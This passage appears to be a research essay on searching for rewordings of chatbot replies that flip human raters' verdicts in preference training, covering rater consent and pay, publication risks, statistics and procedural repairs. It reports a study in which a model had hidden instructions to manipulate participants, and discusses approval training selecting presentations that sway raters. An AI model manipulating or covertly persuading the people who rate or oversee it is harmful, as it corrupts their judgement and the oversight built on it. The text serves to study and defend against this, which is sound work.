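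About a third of the participants learned from cards containing slanted arguments. The others talked to the model for at least five exchanges. In one condition, the model had hidden instructions to push the participant towards a particular view using manipulative tactics. In the other, it had the same kind of hidden goal, but no instruction to manipulate and a warning not to deceive. The researchers counted a flip when a participant crossed the midpoint towards the model's side. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

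The table shows where the conditions differed significantly.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion strengthened | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and manipulation instructions worked better | Model without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards |
| Opinion flipped | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Manipulation instructions beat the other two conditions |
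| Non-financial step, such as a petition | Both beat the cards | No difference | No difference |
| Money committed | No difference | Both beat the cards | No difference |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the eight tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet how often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning others and raising doubts about people's surroundings were associated with more. These associations don't show that the tactics caused the differences, because the model may have chosen its tactics in response to how the conversation was going.

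This is modest evidence that banning manipulative tactics would not weaken a flip search much. However, the conversations could include any arguments, so the study can't show how well changes of order or wording work when the facts stay the same. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a board shouldn't assume that a search found harmless in one country will be harmless in another.

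An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the study. The researchers invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements and stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up, so no one could lose savings or take a harmful pill because of the model's advice. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it. A quiz would be a good idea for a flip search too, since people in a hurry to collect their pay may skip a written debriefing.

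The protection was weaker in the policy conversations because participants' opinions there concerned real questions, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, rather than an invented charity. The procedure ended with the debriefing and included no later check on whether these opinions had returned to where they started. The model also wrote its replies live, so no person could review each one before the participant read it. A search with prepared texts can include a later check and have a person review every text beforehand.

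### Raters who depend on the work

Volunteers can leave a study they dislike, but professional raters may worry that refusing will lose them future work. Many also work for companies that score their accuracy or consistency. If a test deliberately changes a rater's verdict and the company counts the change as carelessness, the company will be punishing the rater for an effect of its own experiment.

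A consistency score is a rough measure even without an adaptive search. At the 14% reversal rate for retested moral dilemmas, a rater who judged 20 items twice would reverse about three verdicts with no change in the wording.

A few rejections can have lasting effects for a worker on a freelance platform. Morabito and colleagues recruited only Prolific workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and more than 100 completed studies. A worker with 100 approvals and three rejections has a rate of 97.1%, too low for a study like theirs, and would need another 47 approvals in a row to reach 98%.

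Testers should pay every rater in full, whatever their verdicts, and keep test items out of raters' performance scores. If payment depends on an attention check, the check should be one that changes in wording can't affect, such as an instruction to select a certain answer. If a study invites participants to give up part of a bonus, as Google DeepMind's did, participants should receive the whole bonus afterwards. The team that runs the search should not tell managers which raters changed their verdicts.

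Consent also has to be a real choice. Under the Common Rule, people who refuse to take part or who leave a study must not lose any benefit to which they are otherwise entitled, and review boards must add safeguards for people who are vulnerable to undue influence, including the economically disadvantaged. A rating company would have to offer other work at the same rate to raters who refuse or leave. The American Psychological Association's code lets psychologists skip consent for some studies of job effectiveness within organisations, but only if there is no risk to participants' employability. A company that sacks raters for inconsistency could meet that condition only if it kept the results from the people who decide whom to sack.

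### Searches tailored to one person

A search can also look for what changes a particular rater's verdicts. Because people remember items, it would have to learn general patterns from many different items, such as "this person rejects advice that opens with a drawback", and would end up with a list of that person's weaknesses.

The list could harm the person it describes. An employer might avoid hiring someone whose verdicts flip easily, and an advertiser or fraudster could exploit the list. One of the privacy conditions for the American exemption is that disclosure would not reasonably risk damaging a person's employability or reputation. A named list of weaknesses seems unlikely to meet that condition, so the testers would have to make the records anonymous or have a board review their privacy protections.

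The EU AI Act has a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban also applies only where there is significant harm, but such harm is easier to imagine when a program has learned that a particular person is in debt and responds to urgency.

The scientific gain from searching on individual raters is uncertain. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found messages tailored to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive, but they also cite Hackenburg and colleagues, who found only small effects. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques and vulnerable groups to future research. It therefore makes sense to start with searches on a whole pool, and to use individual ones only for questions a pool can't answer. An individual search should learn only from verdicts given in the study,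 not from browsing histories or old posts of the kind the Zurich researchers used. The rater should see their own profile at the end, and then the testers should delete it.

### Whether to search at all

The case for searching comes from the 2022 proposal. In a secure setting, developers would optimize one AI to convince people of statements the developers already know to be true or false. A second AI would work out which techniques had succeeded, and a third would learn to detect them. The first AI would then try again on people assisted by the third, and the cycle would repeat until no new techniques appeared. Developers would release only the detector, never the AI trained to manipulate. People would then have some protection against a technique before they met it in ordinary use.

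The proposal also concedes that some techniques may be impossible for humans to understand, that some may work only in situations the tests didn't cover, and that the approach wouldn't be enough against a superintelligent AI. It acknowledges that the approach could also do harm if powerful techniques leaked before the defences were ready.

A flip search on human raters would be hard to keep secret. The 2022 plan can isolate the AI that invents the techniques, but hundreds or thousands of raters would see the texts on their own screens, and any rater could copy them. However, rules that keep the content fixed greatly limit what a search can discover, because it can find a persuasive order for true facts but can't develop a better lie or a more effective threat.

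A similar dispute followed a 2026 essay by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who called for tests of how AI affects people's control over their own beliefs and actions. He wanted realistic simulations of people and large studies of real people. One critic replied that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also show how to use AI to affect them. Another worried that someone could optimize against any test good enough to detect dangerous effects.

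Steinhardt agreed that this was an important side effect, but thought the simulations he had in mind would help evaluators more. They would cover only short-term reactions, which an unscrupulous company could already optimize for on its own users. A simulation would let outside evaluators, who don't have those users, take measurements and compare different companies' models on equal terms.

The reply is convincing for large AI companies, which already have reward models and millions of users. It is less convincing for political campaigns or fraudsters. Like evaluators, they lack users, so they would benefit from a surrogate rater that accurately predicted which wordings reverse verdicts, although ordinary language models may already give them some of that ability.

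The case for searching seems stronger for low-stakes items with fixed content. Training on approval may already select presentations that sway raters, without warning or debriefing them, and a small search with consenting participants could show whether it does. The case is weaker for political items and for searches on individuals, which could harm participants more and produce findings more useful to manipulators.

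An ethics board may be unable to settle whether such a search should be run. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore approve a study that protected its participants but produced findings that would help people manipulate others. Companies and universities need a separate review of that danger before the search starts, so that they can still decide not to run it.

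### Publishing the versions that worked

The text of a successful version may be the least dangerous thing to publish. A reply that makes people reject one gearbox repair has little use elsewhere, and other researchers need the text to check that the facts stayed the same. A general recipe that works on many items is more useful to manipulators, but rating companies also need it to protect their raters. The surrogate rater is probably the most dangerous to publish, since anyone could use it to run new searches on any subject.

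For ordinary items, the testers could publish the original, the winning version and the confirmed shift, and give the surrogate only to researchers who agree to conditions on its use. If they find a strong recipe, they could first tell the companies whose raters are affected and publish after a fixed delay, as security researchers often do with software flaws. A company can't make its raters less susceptible in weeks, as it can repair a program, but it might be able to change its rating form within the delay, for instance by always showing both repair figures. If nobody can think of a defence, the testers could report the size of the effect and withhold the recipe.

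Publishing a collection of successful versions on the open web could also teach later chatbots the wording that moves raters, because AI companies train new models on web text. The 2022 proposal would let detectors, but not other released models, learn about new techniques. Testers can partly achieve this by keeping collections of successful versions behind a login and giving access to people who build detectors or train raters.

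## What a found flip or a failed search shows, and what to do next

Suppose fresh raters confirm the result for the gearbox reply, with 70% accepting the original and 45% accepting the version the search selected. Both versions state the same facts, so the advice can't be sound in one and unsound in the other. At least one of the two majorities therefore reached a verdict that doesn't follow from the content.

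Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used the same reasoning to find mistakes in AI systems when nobody knows the right answers. They rotated or mirrored chess positions in ways that can't affect the game and compared a chess engine's evaluations before and after. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

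### What a flip leaves open

The original verdict isn't necessarily the right one, even though the search chose the other version for its effect. A version that opens with the failure figure might make raters consider a risk they had skimmed over, in which case the 45% would be the better-informed result. To find out which verdict is right, the testers need outside evidence, such as the opinions of several mechanics who work from a bare list of the facts.

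For the same reason, a flip doesn't show that the raters were manipulated. The search keeps any version that lowers acceptance, and a version can do that just by being dull or slightly confusing.

A flip also doesn't show that such versions turn up in normal work. To find out, the testers could count how many of a random sample of real chatbot replies share the winning version's main feature. Counting again after a round of training on raters' approval would show whether the feature was becoming more common.

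One flip also doesn't make someone a bad rater. The chess engine plays better than any human, yet rotating or mirroring a position could change its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. Its evaluations differed by more than a quarter of the full scale in only 0.09% of 200,000 random positions.

Philosophers have argued about how much framing effects should lower our trust in moral judgments generally. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) estimated from earlier experiments that, on average, 80% of people would have given the same verdict under the other frame, with figures ranging from 60% to 96%. She thinks 80% is probably good enough for provisional trust.

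Her estimate may be too generous because it comes from comparing separate groups, and opposite changes cancel out in such comparisons. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that these comparisons can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects.

A search can also combine several frames, and Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how they interact. If three frames each independently determined 20% of verdicts, only about half ($0.8^3 \approx 51\%$) would be unaffected by any of them.

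### Was it just a close call?

A company could reply that the gearbox item was a close call, so a tiny change in presentation was enough to flip the verdict, and neither verdict is much of a mistake. Some evidence supports this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), when two AI replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in only 45.5% of cases. Demaree-Cotton cites research in which framing effects shrank or disappeared when people held strong attitudes, and many of the moral experiments she reviews use dilemmas with no obvious answer.

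Testers can check whether the flips are just close calls by comparing items whose original verdicts were nearly even with items whose original verdicts were lopsided. Suppose they search 30 of each. If 12 near-even items flip and no lopsided ones do, the flips are probably close calls. If six lopsided items flip as well, close calls can't explain all the flips.

The number of flips can still mislead, because flipping a lopsided item takes a much larger push. Suppose raters' inclinations to accept an item follow a bell curve, and a version pushes everyone by the same amount. A push that lowers acceptance from 50% to 40% would lower it from 90% to only about 85%, and getting from 90% to 50% would take a push five times as large. Raters could therefore be equally sensitive to presentation on both sets of items and flip only on the near-even ones, so the testers should also report the size of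 each shift.

The testers also need enough verdicts on each item to sort the items correctly. If 55% of raters would accept an item, a sample of 20 will show at least 65% acceptance about a quarter of the time. The testers might then classify a close item as lopsided and give too much weight to a flip.

Close calls can matter a lot in training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human preferences after reversing 30% of them. Reversing the clearest preferences left most of the training signal intact, but reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. This test is harsher than the effect presentation would normally have, since Wu reversed every preference in the chosen group.

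### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the testers search 60 items and confirm no flips. Let $p$ be the share of all such items that this search would flip. If the 60 are a random sample, the chance that none flips is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If the search flips none of 60 items, the testers can be 95% confident that it would flip no more than about 5% of items. Dividing three by the number of items gives nearly the same bound. With no flips in 20 items the bound is 14%, and with none in 300 it is 1%. If one of the 60 items had flipped, the bound would be about 8%.

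A stronger search might find more flips. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures in the same chess engine when they replaced random sampling of positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates.

The bound also understates how many items could be vulnerable if the search often misses flips. In the earlier halving plan, the search had about a 54% chance of selecting and confirming an effective version if one was among its 32 candidates. At that rate, finding no flips in 60 items is compatible with up to 9% of items being vulnerable. If only 1% of a vulnerable item's versions are effective, a random set of 32 will include at least one 28% of the time. The search would then catch about 15% of vulnerable items, and the upper bound on the share of items that are vulnerable would be about a third.

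Testers can measure this weakness by running the search on a few extra items whose candidates include a version already known to flip the verdict. If the search often fails to select that version, its failure to find a flip on the other items is weak evidence that the raters are robust.

Raters can also be consistently wrong. For example, someone who accepts every reply will never flip. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study of AI answers, human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when researchers swapped the order of two answers. But when both answers contained made-up claims, raters picked a winner in 53% of cases. Choosing the less bad answer may be reasonable, but the winner in those cases still contained made-up claims.

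Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee a sound verdict either, because they may all be responding to the same surface cue, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench*. In some items, the testers should therefore change a fact that ought to affect the verdict. If acceptance stays at 70% when the gearbox repair costs $15,000 instead of $1,500, the raters probably aren't reading the reply.

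### What a report should state

Some existing standards cover parts of this test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, includes plans made before the test, safeguards for human subjects and controls against gaming. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires evaluators who compare AI with people to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and the test conditions. A flip search needs several more entries:

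| Entry | Example for the gearbox reply |
|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Any order, new wording and either repair figure, but no new facts or sources |
| Search method | A named language model writes 32 versions, then sequential halving over five rounds |
| Budget | 3,200 judgments in the search, with the stopping rule |
| Surrogate | None, or the data used to fit it and its accuracy on new versions |
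| Raters | Number, recruitment, pay and what the testers told them |
| Retest rate | 14% over one week, on similar items |
| Confirmation result | 70% and 45% acceptance among fresh raters, with margins of error and the preregistered plan |
| Rejected versions | How many failed the content checks, and which rules they broke |

The rejected versions show how often the search broke the rules, and so how likely it is that a few bad ones got through. The report should also list every item on which the search failed, because readers need the number of failures to calculate the upper bound.

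### Averaging over presentations

Companies often ask several people to judge an item and take the majority verdict, which reduces the effect of individual errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, single raters were right 75.1% of the time and majorities 80.6%. But when all the raters see the same version, a majority vote magnifies any effect of presentation that they share.

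Suppose five people vote on the gearbox reply, and that random rewrites have the same 70% acceptance as the original:

| What the five raters see | Chance that most accept |
|---|---|
| All see the original | 84% |
| All see the selected version | 41% |
| One sees the selected version, four see random rewrites | 77% |

Showing each rater a different version cuts the gap from 43 points to 7. In paired comparisons, the simplest way to do this is to show each order to half the raters. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second reply by 5.1%, possibly because they read it last. Balancing the order would cancel such an effect.

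In training, the company would have to rewrite each chatbot reply before raters saw it and check that the rewrites kept the content. Averaging also can't remove a bias that every version shares. If 70% of raters accept the success frame and 45% accept the failure frame, the average of 57.5% isn't necessarily right.

### Showing versions side by side

People who see two equivalent cases together can notice that they have treated them differently. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 study of moral inconsistency, tested this on 1,313 people, who judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and then judged them again in one of three ways. Some saw the cases on separate screens, some saw each pair on one screen, and some also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether those answers were consistent. The inconsistency score adds up the rating differences within the five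 pairs and runs from 0 to 25.

| Second round | Score before | Score after | Average reduction | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Side by side with prompt | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

Side-by-side judging clearly outperformed separate screens (p < 0.001). Adding the prompt had no clear extra benefit (p = 0.069) and didn't increase the share of pairs that people fully resolved. Nearly half of the inconsistent pairs remained inconsistent even side by side. People can also become consistent by making both answers wrong, so this repair needs a separate accuracy check.

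Asking raters to explain their verdicts is unlikely to work as well. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI replies and, 200 times, secretly showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the reply they had rejected.

A second person may be a better check. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues found that participants recognized inconsistency more readily in other people's moral judgments than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, 2025). A company could show one rater's two verdicts to another rater, without names, and ask whether any difference in content justifies the flip.

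### Changing the form, the training or the question

The format of the rating task can matter more than the wording of the item. Yang and colleagues varied the instructions to a model to produce legal work at three levels of quality, then had 51 lawyers judge it. When the lawyers compared two texts, they preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. When they scored texts against a detailed list of criteria, the better text got the higher score only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), and each judgment took more than twice as long.

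However, the better texts were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which text was longer, and they estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Longer legal analysis may well be better, so favoring it isn't necessarily a bias. But a company that switched from scoring to comparison might make its raters more sensitive to length while believing it had made them more accurate.

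Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could make people apply a chosen rule when saying which of two routes they preferred in a simple delivery game. They tried to steer participants towards judging a route either by the points it earned or by the quality of its decisions.

| Change | People per condition | Shift towards points | Shift towards decision quality |
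|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant score | 39 to 43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people in the rule | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train in one game, test in another | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
| Reword the question | 9 | small (p < 0.05) | not significant |

The researchers suspect that learning the harder rule and then a new game exhausted the participants. The researchers also seem to have treated each preference as a separate observation, so with nine or ten people per condition, the p-values are probably too small.

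Rewording a rating form can change people's judgments in ways the researchers didn't intend. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked people which route they would prefer to start with, hoping this would make them think about expected results. The only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

These experiments measured whether people followed a rule, not whether they resisted changes in presentation. Still, they suggest that a company could train raters to judge the facts separately from the writing. On the form for the gearbox reply, raters might see the costs and both repair figures in a fixed order and judge only whether the recommendation follows from them.

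### Giving raters help

AI assistance can help raters check facts, but they may simply adopt the AI's opinion. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance with fact-checking. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much, while showing only search results and quotations helped them without causing overreliance. The best system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and sent the other cases to people, who saw the search results and quotations. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

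The benefit didn't last. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed an opinion became harmful.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the AI had got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

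Giving people time to do research may not solve this problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were usually right. They then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. On average, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after this research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right.

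Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Half of all participants also had research questions written by the AI, which didn't help. That half got 73% of answers right, compared with 74% for the other half. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted every answer without research would have done about as well.

Raters who have read a persuasive version of the gearbox reply might search for evidence in the same way. Having them look up how such repairs usually turn out before they see the recommendation may be safer, although none of these studies tested that order.

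### Searching again after a repair

Showing the old winning version to raters who use the new procedure tests only whether the company has fixed that one weakness. A form that always gives both repair figures would stop a search from exploiting the choice between them, but the position of the recommendation might still change verdicts. The form may also introduce new effects, as the reworded question did in the delivery game. Such a fix could fail against a new search, as many published defences for AI models did.

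The testers therefore need to run a new search against the whole repaired procedure, including any assistant and any automatic rewriting. They should give the model that writes the versions a description of the repair, since a chatbot in training would in effect learn to adapt to it. If raters learn the new procedure over several weeks, the testers should repeat the search once the raters are experienced, because the benefit of assistance faded with practice in the DeepMind study.

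To judge whether the repair worked, the testers should search for flips under the old and new procedures at the same time, using the same items, method and budget and assigning raters at random. Otherwise, the second search might find fewer flips only because it was weaker or by chance. Under the earlier plan, each search of 20 items costs about $16,000, so the comparison would cost about $32,000.

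The new search should also include items with altered facts. If the repaired procedure produces no flips but raters still accept a $15,000 gearbox repair, the company has made their verdicts more consistent but no better.
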